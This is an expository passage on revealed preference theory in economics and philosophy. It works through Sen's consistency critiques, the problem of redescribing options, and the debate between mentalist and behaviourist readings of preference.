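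The British game theorist Ken Binmore rejects this description. He uses preferences only to summarize choices, so a prisoner who keeps quiet when he could have gone free doesn't have the preferences that make the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Cyril Hédoin assessed this "neo-Samuelsonian" position in *Sen's Criticism of Revealed Preference Theory and Its 'Neo-Samuelsonian Critique'* (2016). Its defenders say that revealed preference theory never denied that people have motives, so Sen's distinction between preference and choice doesn't undermine the theory. Hédoin thinks this partly answers Sen, but that Sen's criticism still matters outside consumer choice and markets.

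The neo-Samuelsonian can still predict that prisoners with such a code will keep quiet. But he can't say that the code made them better off, because their choices don't show how much each of them dislikes prison. Someone forecasting grocery sales may never need that information.

### Interests that nobody can fail to pursue

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen next criticized the assumption that people pursue their own interest in every act. He pointed out that we can define a person's interests so that she furthers them whatever she does. If a woman prefers whatever she chooses, and whatever she prefers is in her interest, then she is looking after herself even when she gives away her savings. *Instrumental Rationality versus Practical* (2016) separates two claims that this reasoning conflates. The claim that a person maximizes something is fairly innocuous, but the claim that she always maximizes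 her own advantage is implausible.

In *Rational Fools*, Sen called this approach "definitional egoism" and observed that it requires nothing of a person except consistency. This is the definitional charge, but he directed it at self-interest. Sen also thought his criticisms did not depend on whether economists called self-interested behaviour "rational".

Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment to describe the motives that definitional egoism hides. If hearing about torture makes you miserable and you try to stop it, you are acting from sympathy. If hearing about it leaves you no worse off but you try to stop the torture because you think it is wrong, you are acting from commitment.

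Sen told a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains, the second asks which he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second asks why he is complaining, since that's the one he got. The first boy might have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he would have enjoyed his friend's pleasure more than the extra apple, or out of good manners, while still wanting the large one. His choice would have been the same in both cases, but the second boy's reply is a good answer only in the first.

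Economists had already accounted for sympathy. Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, sets out three assumptions that Sen later distinguished: a person's welfare depends only on her own life, her only goal is her own welfare, and she bases every choice on her own goal. Gary Becker dropped the first when he put altruism into the utility function, but he kept the other two. An economist could also add to the utility function the satisfaction a person gets from keeping her commitments. According to Osmani, Sen's answer is that people value commitments for more than this satisfaction, and often make great personal sacrifices for them.

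Choices alone can't settle that disagreement, since a utility function that includes the satisfaction will fit the same acts. Sen objected that economists used one ranking to describe a person's interests, her welfare, her view of what she should do and what she actually does, and he asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" He proposed adding metarankings, which are rankings of preference orderings. For example, a smoker might rank her own preferences below those of someone who doesn't enjoy cigarettes.

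### Alpha, beta and the last apple

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) called the idea of internal consistency "essentially confused", because we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms. Two statements can contradict each other, as "it is raining" and "it is not raining" do. Taking an apple on one occasion and leaving it on another are acts rather than statements, and they conflict only if we add some account of what the person was trying to do.

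Sen's examples are easiest to follow with two conditions that he named alpha and beta in earlier work. If a chooser finds several options on a menu equally acceptable, we count all of them as chosen.

- **Alpha** is about contraction. If she chooses an option from a menu, she must also choose it from any smaller menu that still contains it.
- **Beta** is about expansion. If she chooses two options from a menu, then in any larger menu she must choose both of them or neither.

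Sen illustrated them with champions. Alpha requires that a world champion from Pakistan also be a champion of Pakistan. Beta requires that if two players share the title of Pakistan and one of them is a world champion, the other is too. When we can observe the choices from every finite menu, an ordering rationalizes them if and only if they satisfy both conditions. If the chooser takes only one option each time, beta never applies, so alpha is enough. Of the 24 possible patterns in the café with three drinks, alpha rules out the 18 that no strict ordering could produce.

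The following choices all violate alpha. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa published the restaurant case in 1957, and the others are Sen's or close variants of his.

| Case | Choice from the smaller menu | Choice from the larger menu | What the addition does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last apple | nothing, rather than the only apple | an apple, when there are two | lifts a rule against taking the last one |
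| Cake | the small slice, rather than the medium | the medium slice, when there is also a large one | lifts a rule against taking the largest |
| Tea | tea with an acquaintance, rather than staying home | staying home, when he also offers cocaine | gives information about him |
| Restaurant | fish, rather than steak | steak, when there are also frog's legs and snails | gives information about the kitchen |
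| Fast | bread, rather than nothing | nothing, when there is also a full dinner | turns going without into a fast |

The diner wants steak only if the cook is good. He doesn't intend to order frog's legs, but he believes that only good restaurants serve them. For the tea case, *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) separates the items on the menu from the consequences that the guest cares about. She prefers tea in a house without drugs (worth 10 to her, say) to staying home (5), and staying home to tea in a house with drugs (0). Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the host keeps cocaine. Accepting the tea then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than 5, so she goes. Once he offers cocaine, she knows that tea is worth 0, so she stays home.

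These two cases are the easiest for a defender of the axioms, who can reply that the maximization hypothesis never covered options whose likely consequences change with the menu. The guest with the apple is a harder case because she already knows everything relevant. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, explain that the diner could say he wants a well-cooked steak without mentioning the menu, while the polite guest can't state her rule without mentioning what else is in the bowl.

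A man who refuses dinner is fasting, while a man with no food is starving, so two choices can look the same to an observer and be different acts. That contrast alone doesn't violate alpha, because the starving man has no other option. The violation appears when we add bread. Suppose going hungry is a protest only if the man could have eaten well. He then has a reason to refuse bread and dinner when he is offered both, but no reason to refuse bread when it is the only food.

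Menu dependence, where the ranking of two options changes with what else is on the menu, also occurs outside manners and protest. Luce and Raiffa described an arbitrator who considers how disappointed each side will be. In a simple numerical version, three settlements would give Ann and Ben utilities of (10, 0), (6, 5) and (4, 8). The arbitrator measures how far each person falls short of the most they could get from any available settlement, and picks the settlement whose larger shortfall is smallest. The shortfalls are 0 and 8 under the first settlement, 4 and 3 under the second, and 6 and 0 under the third, so he picks the second. If the first settlement becomes unavailable, Ann can get 6 at most. The second now leaves shortfalls of 0 and 3, and the third leaves 2 and 0, so he picks the third. His choices violate alpha, although he applied the same principle both times.

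A person can also choose foolishly and still be consistent. A customer who likes coffee best and juice least, but always takes the available drink she likes least, satisfies both alpha and beta. Her choices look like those of someone who loves juice. Osmani concludes that, in general, internal consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for maximizing an objective.

The main formal result of Sen's 1993 paper concerned group choice. Kenneth Arrow had proved that no method of combining individual rankings into a social ranking can meet a short list of modest conditions. Arrow required the social ranking to be an ordering, but Sen proved a version of the theorem that imposes no internal consistency on social choice. Giving up consistency for society as a whole therefore does not avoid the impossibility.

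### The most comfortable chair

Sen gave his own formal treatment in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997). He imagined a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host put her in the most comfortable chair, but who won't rush to take it herself. She would end up in the same chair either way. Sen called sitting in that chair a culmination outcome. A comprehensive outcome also includes how she came to sit there, and the guest has preferences about that too.

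Sen offered two ways to represent such a person. Either her ranking changes with the menu, or she has a fixed ranking but chooses only from the options she considers permissible. In the second case, the guest with the cake ranks large over medium over small, but never allows herself the largest slice on the plate. When there are two slices, she can take only the small one. When there are three, she can take the small or the medium, and she takes the medium because she ranks it higher.

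We can always turn the second description into the first by moving every forbidden option to the bottom of the ranking for that menu. The guest then ranks small over medium when those are the only two slices, and medium over small when there is also a large one. We can't tell from her choices which description is right, though only the second explains why she still visibly wants the large slice.

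Sen insisted that the guest is still maximizing. Osmani quotes his remark that "for each menu there is a clear and cogent ordering" behind her decision. But if the ordering may change with the menu in any way at all, the claim that she maximizes is vacuous, because we can rank whatever she took from each menu above everything else on it. Sen's broader notion of maximization has empirical content only if something limits how the ordering changes, and in his examples the norm sets that limit.

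A norm can be very restrictive. Suppose someone always chooses her second favourite from a menu, according to a strict ordering. With three options, the six possible orderings produce six different patterns of choice out of a possible 24. This theory therefore rules out as many patterns as maximization does, and the two permit none of the same patterns because none of the six satisfies alpha. Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner gave axioms for a similar rule in 1996. Bossert and Suzumura object that it doesn't describe politeness very well. A polite guest who prefers apples to oranges needn't leave the last apple and take the last orange, since everyone else may prefer oranges.

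Sen also wanted to allow for incomplete rankings. Suppose a woman can't say which of two jobs, one in Paris and one in London, is better, but doesn't consider them equally good. She would accept either. Then a second London firm offers her the same job with higher pay. She would now accept the Paris job or the better-paid London job, but not the first London job. This violates beta, which requires her to keep accepting both of the original jobs or neither. Sen called an option maximal if no other is better, and optimal if it is at least as good as every other. In both cases, the jobs she would accept are maximal but not optimal. He thought a rational person could settle for a maximal option, which seems better than never choosing because no option is optimal.

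### Putting the norm into the theory

Bossert and Suzumura tried to reconcile Sen's examples with revealed preference theory. They first list what the norm forbids on each menu, such as taking the apple when it is the only one. A choice is then rationalizable if some ordering ranks it at or above everything the norm permits. When the guest leaves the last apple, she reveals nothing about how much she wants it, because the norm had already excluded it. When she takes one of two apples, she reveals that she prefers an apple to nothing. An ordering that ranks apples above nothing fits both choices.

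They also proved that such an ordering exists exactly when the choices pass a revised test. In this test, a chosen option counts as directly revealed preferred only to the other options that the norm permitted on that occasion. If an option permitted on some menu is revealed preferred, directly or through a chain, to everything else permitted on that menu, it must be among the options chosen from it. Choices can fail this test because the economist has to specify the norm before seeing them. If he could invent the norm afterwards, he could suppose that it forbade everything the guest didn't choose, and she would always pass.

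Bhattacharyya and colleagues think this method overstates how strictly people obey rules. A man who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may take the last mango, even though he would leave the last pear, because he cares about manners but cares more about the mango. The method also fits the arbitrator poorly, since no rule forbids him to disappoint anyone.

They therefore build the norm into the description of the options. Taking the same fruit from two different menus counts as two options only if the difference matters to the guest. Taking the last apple and taking an apple when others are left are different options, while taking an apple from a bowl of five and taking one from a bowl of six are the same option. The mango lover can now rank taking the last mango above taking a pear from a full bowl, and taking a pear from a full bowl above taking the last pear. If no differences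 between menus matter, this is the ordinary theory. If every difference matters, no option appears on more than one menu, so some ordering fits any choices.

Bossert and Suzumura describe their result as "peaceful co-existence" between revealed preference theory and Sen's criticism. Bhattacharyya and colleagues disagree, even though their own method is more general. Neither method refutes Sen's claim about rationality, because to apply either one, the economist has to know that the guest cares whether an apple is the last one, and he can't learn this from the axioms. If he knows nothing about her manners, he will describe her options as "apple" and "nothing" and judge her inconsistent. Bhattacharyya and colleagues add that starting from preferences instead of choices wouldn't help, because an economist still has to decide what the preferences are about.

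The axioms are still testable, and Sen's argument doesn't require them to be untestable. His guest takes an apple from a fuller bowl but declines the last one, which alpha rules out. An economist who used alpha to predict that she would take the last apple would be wrong. Sen denies only that violating alpha makes her irrational.

Like Dasgupta and colleagues, Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that an outside observer can never be certain that the guest is incoherent, because she may always have some concern that his description of her options leaves out. He can still look for evidence of that concern. If she didn't take the last apple because she was being polite, she should be more willing to take it when nobody else is at the table.

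## Can every inconsistency be removed by redescribing the options?

If an economist may count the last apple as a different option from an apple in a full bowl, he may also count Tuesday's coffee as a different option from Monday's. No two occasions are exactly alike, so a defender of maximization can always answer an apparent inconsistency by saying that the options were different. This is the strongest form of the charge that utility maximization can be fitted to any behavior.

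A defender of utility maximization can easily remove such inconsistencies by including the date in the description of each drink. No option then appears on more than one menu, so some preference ordering fits a customer's choices even if they form a cycle.

### Stew on cold days

Some redescriptions are reasonable. Dasgupta and colleagues imagine a man who orders beef stew in cold weather and rice salad in hot weather. An observer who doesn't know the weather sees him choose stew from {stew, salad} one day and salad from the same menu another day. Described that way, he has no choice function. If the observer includes the weather, there are four options: stew in the cold, salad in the cold, stew in the heat and salad in the heat. The man now chooses from two different menus, and an ordering fits his choices.

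The weather differs from the date because cold days come round again. Over ten cold days and ten hot ones, he could order in 2²⁰ different ways. The number that a strict ordering can rationalize depends on how finely the observer divides the options:

| What distinguishes the options | Sequences of orders that fit |
|---|---|
| The dish | 2 |
| The dish and the weather | 4 |
| The dish and the date | 1,048,576 |

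Adding the weather doubles the number of sequences that fit but still rules out more than a million. Adding the date rules out nothing.

The weather is less clearly part of what the man chooses. The philosopher John Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that welfare economists sometimes confuse what causes a preference with what the preference is about. If cold weather only makes the man fonder of stew, it is a cause of his preference. If he wants stew because it warms him up, stew in January gives him something that stew in July doesn't, and the weather belongs in the description of the option. He would order the same meals in either case, so his orders don't show which description is right.

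### What a violation can show

To refute the maximization hypothesis, an observer has to list a person's options, watch her choose and show that no ordering fits her choices. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that the list is the main obstacle. If her choices violate WARP and the list is correct, she isn't a maximizer. If the list is wrong, her choices might satisfy or violate WARP on the correct list. The observer can't tell which is the case, because he has tested two hypotheses together, that she chooses consistently and that he has listed her options as she sees them.

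He can't solve this by trying every possible list. A cup of coffee has endless features, such as the colour of the cup, the music and the person at the next table, and any of them might matter to her.

The same problem arises when someone passes the consistency test. Suppose a customer takes coffee when the cups are white and tea when they are blue. An observer who treats the colour of the cup as part of each option will find her consistent. But if she doesn't care about the cups and hasn't noticed them, she has, as she sees it, chosen differently from the same menu. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that observation alone can neither refute nor verify the hypothesis, unless the observer controls every conceivable feature of the situation and knows that he does. They doubt that anyone could design such an experiment.

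They present this as a case of the Duhem–Quine thesis, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. According to the thesis, scientists always test a hypothesis together with assumptions about instruments, background conditions and so on, so they can blame a failed prediction on one of those assumptions instead of the hypothesis.

Whether maximization is worse off than other hypotheses depends on which claim we mean. The claim that a person maximizes under *some* description of her options is true of everyone, as the trick with the dates proves, so it is vacuous in a way that Newton's theory is not. The claim that she maximizes over the options as she sees them could be false, and here the comparison with other sciences seems fair. Astronomers can't check every unseen body that might be pulling on a planet, but they can look for a particular one. Similarly, an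 economist who thinks the weather explains why the man chose stew can turn up the heating in January and see whether he switches to salad.

### Maurice stays at home

The psychologist Amos Tversky raised the problem for expected utility in 1975. Suppose someone chooses a certain $3,000 rather than an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but chooses a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 rather than a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. These choices violate independence, because mixing the same 75 per cent chance of nothing into each option in the first pair produces the second pair.

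A defender can reply that winning nothing is worse if you have just turned down a certain $3,000, because you will regret it. Suppose $4,000 has a utility of 4, $3,000 has 3, nothing has 0, and nothing with regret has −2. The certain $3,000 then has a higher expected utility than an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 (3 against 2.8), and a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 has a higher expected utility than a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 (0.8 against 0.75). Tversky accepted that feelings such as regret could be genuine consequences. But he argued that if nothing limits what counts as a consequence, we can always interpret the consequences so that the axioms hold, and the theory is empty.

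In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome used the problem against a view of rationality that goes back to David Hume. A Humean believes that no preference is irrational on its own. Extreme Humeans accept no further limits on preferences, while moderate Humeans think some combinations are irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

Broome's example is a man called Maurice. He would rather stay at home than go to Rome, rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out Maurice's defence. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, but staying at home when he could have gone to Rome would not. He therefore has four options, and he ranks them like this:

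home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering

This ordering fits all three of his choices. Broome objects that if Maurice may always divide his options in this way, transitivity will never constrain anyone's choices. We could stop him by saying that he has no good reason to distinguish the two ways of staying at home, but a Humean can't say that without admitting that a single preference can be irrational. Broome concludes that a Humean must either adopt an extreme form of the view or give it up.

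Mamou replies that decision theory starts from a description that is supposed to include everything the person cares about. Maurice can't claim that the three-option description and the four-option description both do this. He is irrational if the first does, but not if the second does. A separate theory would be needed to determine which description is right, and Mamou thinks philosophers should develop one. This may save the moderate Humean from contradiction, but it doesn't help an observer tell whether Maurice is maximizing, because the observer still has to find out which description is correct.

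### Pairs that nobody can choose between

Maurice's new ordering commits him, by transitivity, to preferring "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering, since he prefers "home instead of Rome" to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. But nobody can offer him that choice, because once mountaineering is available, staying at home becomes "home instead of mountaineering".

He could only ever face three of the six pairs among his four options. These three pairs link the options in a line, so his choices can't form a cycle, and each of the eight possible combinations of choices fits some ordering. If we also split Rome and mountaineering according to the alternative he rejects, there are six options and 15 pairs, 12 of which he could never face.

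It isn't obvious what a preference between such options would be. In *Ethics out of Economics*, Broome (1999) adopts a definition common in economics, on which a person prefers A to B if she would choose A given the choice. This definition works badly when the choice is impossible, and an economist who defines preference by actual choices can't use these preferences at all.

James Dreier nevertheless tried to use them to defend the moderate Humean, in *Rational preference* (1996). On Mamou's account, Dreier would ask Maurice whether he cares which alternative he turns down when he stays home. If he does, he will rank staying home when the alternative is Rome above mountaineering, at least in imagination, and his choices are rational. If he simply hadn't noticed that his preferences went in a circle, his choices are irrational.

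Mamou objects to Dreier's test with two variations on the Maurice example. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but because going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She prefers skiing to staying at home, whatever the alternative, so she fails the test although her choices seem reasonable. Alanis is like Mauricette, except that she would rather stay at home after turning down Rome than go skiing, because she is relieved not to be homesick in Rome. She passes, but for a reason that has nothing to do with mountaineering.

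Dreier could answer that Mauricette has divided a different option. For her there are two ways of going to Rome, so we should test whether she ranks going to Rome instead of skiing above staying at home. But then we have to know what she cares about before we can choose which comparison to test. Mamou adds that checking every such comparison would be a lot to ask of someone who only wants to show that she is rational.

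We can test Maurice's explanation without offering him an impossible choice. If he fears looking like a coward, he should stay at home when nobody else will learn that he turned down the mountains. His explanation also implies that he should go to Rome when all three options are available, because staying at home would still look cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering.

Redescribing the options in this way reduces the number of choice patterns that the theory rules out. With three undivided options, as in the café, there are 24 ways to choose one option from each of the three pairs and one from the full menu, and strict orderings rationalize 6 of them. If staying at home counts as a different option whenever mountaineering is available, strict orderings rationalize 10. If every option counts as a different one on each menu, they rationalize all 24.

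### Reasons, promises and laboratories

Broome proposed a limit on how finely anyone may divide the options. Two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Mamou describes another rule Broome considered, under which Maurice keeps his four options but must be indifferent between the two ways of staying at home unless he has a good reason to prefer one. His choices are irrational under either rule unless avoiding the appearance of cowardice is such a reason.

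Broome's rule would still count some choices as inconsistent. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people about a disease that was expected to kill 600. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and another had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, most people chose the certain one. When the researchers described the same programmes by the number who would die, most chose the gamble. The same people live and die under either description, so it is hard to see how the wording could justify a preference. The rule would therefore not let a defender treat 200 people being saved and 400 people dying as different outcomes.

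But the rule fits better in a theory of how people should choose than in a theory of how they do choose. Suppose a superstitious customer drinks coffee only from white cups and tea only from blue ones. If the colour of a cup can't justify a preference, she counts as inconsistent under the rule, yet an economist who includes the colour in the description of her options can predict every order she places. The rule also requires the economist to decide what counts as a good reason for a preference, which he can't learn from shoppers' receipts.

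The economist could instead name the relevant features before he sees the data. Suppose he announces in December that the diner cares only about the dish and the weather. If the diner then orders salad on one freezing day and stew on the next, the economist was wrong. Either the diner cares about something else or he isn't a maximizer, and we can't tell which from these two meals. The economist can then add another feature, such as whether the diner has a cold, but he has to test the new description on later meals because he can't count the meals that suggested it as evidence for it.

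Experiments leave fewer features to worry about. Participants in the budget experiments made their choices in a single session, so the weather and most of their circumstances stayed the same. An experimenter can also change one feature at random to see whether it matters, as with the heating and the stew. But he can never hold everything fixed, because participants make their choices one after another and may get bored or want variety. So Dasgupta and colleagues are right that no experiment gives logically conclusive proof. But that is a very high standard, and a critic who applies it to economics should also apply it to chemistry.

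### The price of another ordering

Another approach is to permit redescription but measure how much of it is needed. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) allow a person to have several strict orderings, as long as her choice from each menu is the best available option according to at least one of them. They then count the fewest orderings that can explain all her choices, which is one for an ordinary maximizer.

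Each ordering works like a hidden circumstance, such as the weather. If we add the circumstance to the description of every option, a single ordering of the new options explains all her choices. The redescription therefore needs as many versions of each option as there are orderings.

Suppose there are *N* options and we see a person choose from every menu. *N* orderings are always enough to explain her choices, because we can give each option an ordering that ranks it first. Whatever she takes, we say she was using the ordering with that option at the top.

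In fact *N* − 1 orderings are enough. We pick an option *b* that she does not take from the full menu. For each of the other options, we write an ordering with that option first and *b* second. There are *N* − 1 of these, and they cover every case:

- If she takes an option other than *b*, the ordering with that option at the top explains her choice.
- If she takes *b*, she can't be choosing from the full menu, so some other option *x* is missing. The ordering with *x* first and *b* second explains her choice, because *b* is the best option left when *x* is unavailable.

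With three drinks, two orderings can explain any pattern of choices. For example, a customer might choose coffee over tea, tea over juice and juice over coffee, and take coffee from the full menu. The ordering coffee > tea > juice explains every choice except juice over coffee, which the ordering juice > tea > coffee explains.

Kalai and colleagues prove that as the number of options grows, the proportion of choice functions that need fewer than the maximum of *N* − 1 orderings approaches zero.

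When there are many options, finding that a few orderings account for someone's choices is therefore informative, because few of the possible patterns of choice would fit. Six drinks give 57 menus with at least two options. A pair of orderings allows at most two choices from each menu, so it fits at most 2⁵⁷ patterns. There are 258,840 such pairs, and even if no pattern fit more than one of them, together they would cover fewer than one in 300,000 of the possible patterns.

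Two orderings are enough to explain some familiar violations. The restaurant customer who changes his order when frog's legs are on the menu needs one ordering for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. Two are also enough for the person Kalai and colleagues describe who does what is most moral unless it would harm her too much, and then does what is best for herself.

Other simple rules require more orderings. A person who always takes her second favourite of *N* options needs log₂ *N* orderings, rounded up, so with 16 slices of cake she needs four. A voter who lines up the candidates from left to right and always picks the middle one needs far more. With 100 candidates, and considering only lists with an odd number of them, he needs more than 40 orderings and at most 91. The number of orderings measures how far someone's choices are from maximizing a single ordering. A high number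 doesn't mean that the choices are hard to explain, since this voter follows one short rule.

Counting the orderings also leaves out the rule for when each one applies. In the restaurant the rule is simple, since it depends only on whether frog's legs are on the menu. If two orderings applied to menus in no discernible pattern, the count would still be two, but we couldn't predict what the customer would order from a new menu. Kalai and colleagues admit that their measure is crude for this reason. They recommend it mainly for an observer who knows nothing about the context. If the observer knows that the person with the cake is worried about seeming greedy, they think he should add greediness to the description of her options, even if a few orderings would also fit her choices.

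## Does preference explain choice or only restate it?

Suppose an economist says that the customer ordered coffee because she prefers it to tea. If that means only that she takes coffee when she could have tea, he has restated her choice without explaining it. This is the circularity argument. No revealed preference test can rebut it, because a theory can rule out many patterns of choice without explaining the ones that occur. Similarly, a tide table would be wrong if high tide came an hour late, but it doesn't explain why the sea rises.

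Whether the argument works depends on what economists mean by a preference. Behaviourists take it to be only a pattern in someone's choices, while mentalists take it to be a state of mind that, together with the person's beliefs, causes those choices. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, points out that behaviourists are defining only the technical term. An economist who accepts their definition can still be talking about her state of mind when she tells a waiter that she prefers red wine.

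### Patterns across menus

Behaviourists can reply that the explanation is circular only if we look at one choice at a time. Suppose a customer chooses coffee over tea on Monday and tea over juice on Tuesday. If she then chooses once from {coffee, juice} and once from all three drinks, there are 2 × 3 = 6 possible pairs of choices, but only coffee both times fits a strict ordering consistent with her earlier choices. An economist who infers her ranking from the first two choices and uses it to predict the next two isn't using any choice to explain itself. Economists do the same on a larger scale when they estimate a utility function from observed choices and use it to predict choices from new menus.

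Binmore and the philosopher Don Ross, who defends a similar view, can say this without denying that people have motives, because they don't use the word "preference" to mean a motive.

In 2008 the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a stricter position they called mindless economics. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, attribute three claims to them: that economists should test their theories only against people's choices, that two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory, and that a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximization of something.

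Gul and Pesendorfer also turned the charge of vacuity against their critics. In a passage quoted in a blog post, *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), they consider an economist who bases a new theory on evidence other than choices. They argue that choices can test the theory if it predicts new behaviour, and that otherwise "the modification is vacuous".

### Romeo's mistake

The philosopher Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concluded that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. One of his objections, which he illustrates with Romeo, is that a choice based on a false belief can be misleading about the chooser's preferences.

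Romeo finds Juliet asleep in the tomb, believes she is dead and drinks poison. He could have lived with her, so an observer who lists his options by their actual outcomes will record that he preferred death to a life with Juliet. In fact, Romeo ranked a life with Juliet first, death second and a life without her last. He chose death because he thought a life with her was no longer possible.

The same act would fit a Romeo who knew Juliet was asleep but preferred death to living with her. We could distinguish the two by waking Juliet and watching whether he still reaches for the poison. But this test works only if he believes what he sees, so we still rely on a claim about his beliefs.

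Observing more choices doesn't always show why someone makes them. Suppose a customer prefers a ticket for a free coffee on Saturday if it rains to a ticket for one if it is sunny. She may think that the chance of rain is 2/3 and that a coffee is worth 3 to her in any weather, which gives the tickets expected utilities of 2 and 1. Or she may think that the chance of rain is 1/2 and that a coffee is worth 4 to her in the rain and 2 in the sun, which gives the same expected utilities. If we adjust the values of other prizes in the same proportions, the two explanations agree about every bet on Saturday's weather, so we can't learn which is right from her choices among those bets. Tests of subjective expected utility avoid this problem by assuming that a prize is worth the same in any weather.

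New information can separate the two explanations. Suppose she reads and believes a forecast that puts the chance of rain at 1/2. If the first explanation is right, she becomes indifferent between the tickets, and if the second is right, she still prefers the rain ticket. We can then infer something about her earlier beliefs from her choice, but only because we know that she read the forecast and trusted it.

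Hausman also objected that choices can't supply all the preferences that game theory needs. In the ultimatum game, the first player's offer depends partly on whether he would rather have it accepted or rejected, but only the other player gets to choose between those outcomes. Hausman thinks economists were right to worry about whether their theories could be tested, but that they mistook this worry for a reason to avoid referring to states of mind. The economist Schipper makes a similar argument against Gul and Pesendorfer, that standard economics has content no general choice procedure can reveal.

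### Preferences as causes

Hausman defines a preference as a total subjective comparative evaluation, meaning a person's ranking of her options in light of everything she considers relevant. By this definition, someone who keeps a promise out of what Sen called commitment, even though it leaves her worse off, is still doing what she prefers. Her preference causes her choice only in combination with her beliefs. Romeo preferred being with Juliet to dying, but he drank the poison because he believed she was dead.

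Dietrich and List give a general argument for treating preferences as real. It has three premises:

1. Our best theories of decision-making contain relations or functions that play the role of preferences or beliefs.
2. In a normal science, we should provisionally accept that the things our best theories are committed to are real, unless we have separate reasons to doubt the theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.

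Dietrich and List argue that economists should accept preferences much as physicists accept electrons. They also object that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with its subject. Archaeologists study old pots, but their theories are about the people who used them. Even an economist who accepts only choices as evidence can therefore believe that preferences lie behind those choices.

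The second premise is harder to accept for utility functions than for electrons. Nobody would claim that every utility function that fits the café receipts describes the customer's mind. Dietrich and List's definition of commitment allows for this, because it covers only what every acceptable interpretation of a theory includes. The economist would have to accept that the customer has some ranking, but not that she has the particular one he constructed.

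Dietrich and List argue that a preference ranking is a state of mind. They appeal to functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of the role it plays in producing behaviour, whatever it is made of. Their argument needs only the weaker claim that playing this role is a sign of a mental state. Economists apply the same theory of choice to firms, however, so the argument seems to imply that firms have mental states too. A functionalist can accept that, but many economists who model a firm as a maximizer would not.

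### Thoma's defence

The philosopher Johanna Thoma accepts that economists need to know something about people's beliefs, but only to describe their options. She calls this a limited mentalism in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020). Beck repeats Thoma's example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado cream. An economist who records that Sam chose wasabi will predict his next meal badly, so the economist should record that Sam chose what he took to be avocado cream. Romeo likewise chose death over what he believed would be a life without Juliet. In both cases the economist can still use "preference" to mean a pattern of choice, without saying what motivated it.

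Thoma has two rules for describing options. The description must agree with what the person believes about the options, provided those beliefs are consistent. It must also include any feature she perceives that affects her choices, meaning that in some situation she would choose differently if she believed the feature was absent.

Beck objects that the second rule reintroduces motives under another name. The obvious reason a feature would change someone's choice is that she cares about it, so an economist who looks for such features is finding out what she cares about. Thoma could answer that the economist needs to know only *that* a feature changes her choices, which he can learn by varying it. That seems a fair answer for a feature like the colour of a cup.

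A more serious problem is that the second rule, taken literally, allows too much redescription. If the customer switches from coffee to tea when the café also has juice, she can see the juice and it changes her choice, so the rule requires us to treat coffee when juice is on the menu as a different option from coffee when it isn't. If we redescribe options this way for every menu, a preference ordering can fit any choices. Thoma's rule may describe people's options accurately, but an economist who wants a testable theory needs a stricter one.

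In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma argues against the mentalist alternative. Her example is a woman who drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit both choices to one ordering, an economist has to rank options such as "coffee on a day without a meeting" and "tea before a meeting". People rarely have anything so detailed in mind when they order a drink. On the first day, the woman may think only that she likes coffee, without considering meetings. Thoma concludes that economists' preferences are not the desires we cite in everyday explanations.

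Beck replies that the preference could be the whole mechanism that leads the woman to choose coffee on one day and tea on the other, even if she is unaware of most of it. Thoma had anticipated this reply. She thinks we gain nothing by calling the mechanism a preference, since we can still say only that the woman chose coffee because she preferred it.

Beck agrees that this explains little about a single choice, but thinks that preferences can explain a large set of choices by limiting which mechanisms could have produced them. Suppose we have seen the woman only on days without meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea summarizes all the choices we have seen, but it misdescribes the mechanism that produced them. This is a good objection to anyone who identifies preferences with actual choices. It is weaker against Thoma, who also counts what a person *would* choose and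 so can reject the function too, because it is wrong about what the woman would order before a meeting.

Hausman replies to Thoma that a hypothetical choice isn't a choice. Saying that someone would take toast over bran flakes if she had the option attributes a disposition to her now. He counts that disposition as a mental preference because what she would do depends on what she would believe.

### Dispositions, contexts and unification

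Francesco Guala also thinks that preferences are dispositions, but draws a different conclusion. In *Are preferences for real?* (2012), he warned that the commonsense belief in preferences tends to collapse into behaviourism, which can't treat preferences as causes of action. His later paper *Preferences* describes them as dispositions that depend on belief and can have many different physical causes. Similarly, a wine glass and a biscuit are fragile for different reasons. Fragility is also a disposition in that a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Guala's account fits economists' use of one theory for people and organizations. The main difficulty, raised by Hausman's example of toast and bran flakes, is that a person's disposition to act on her beliefs looks very much like a state of mind.

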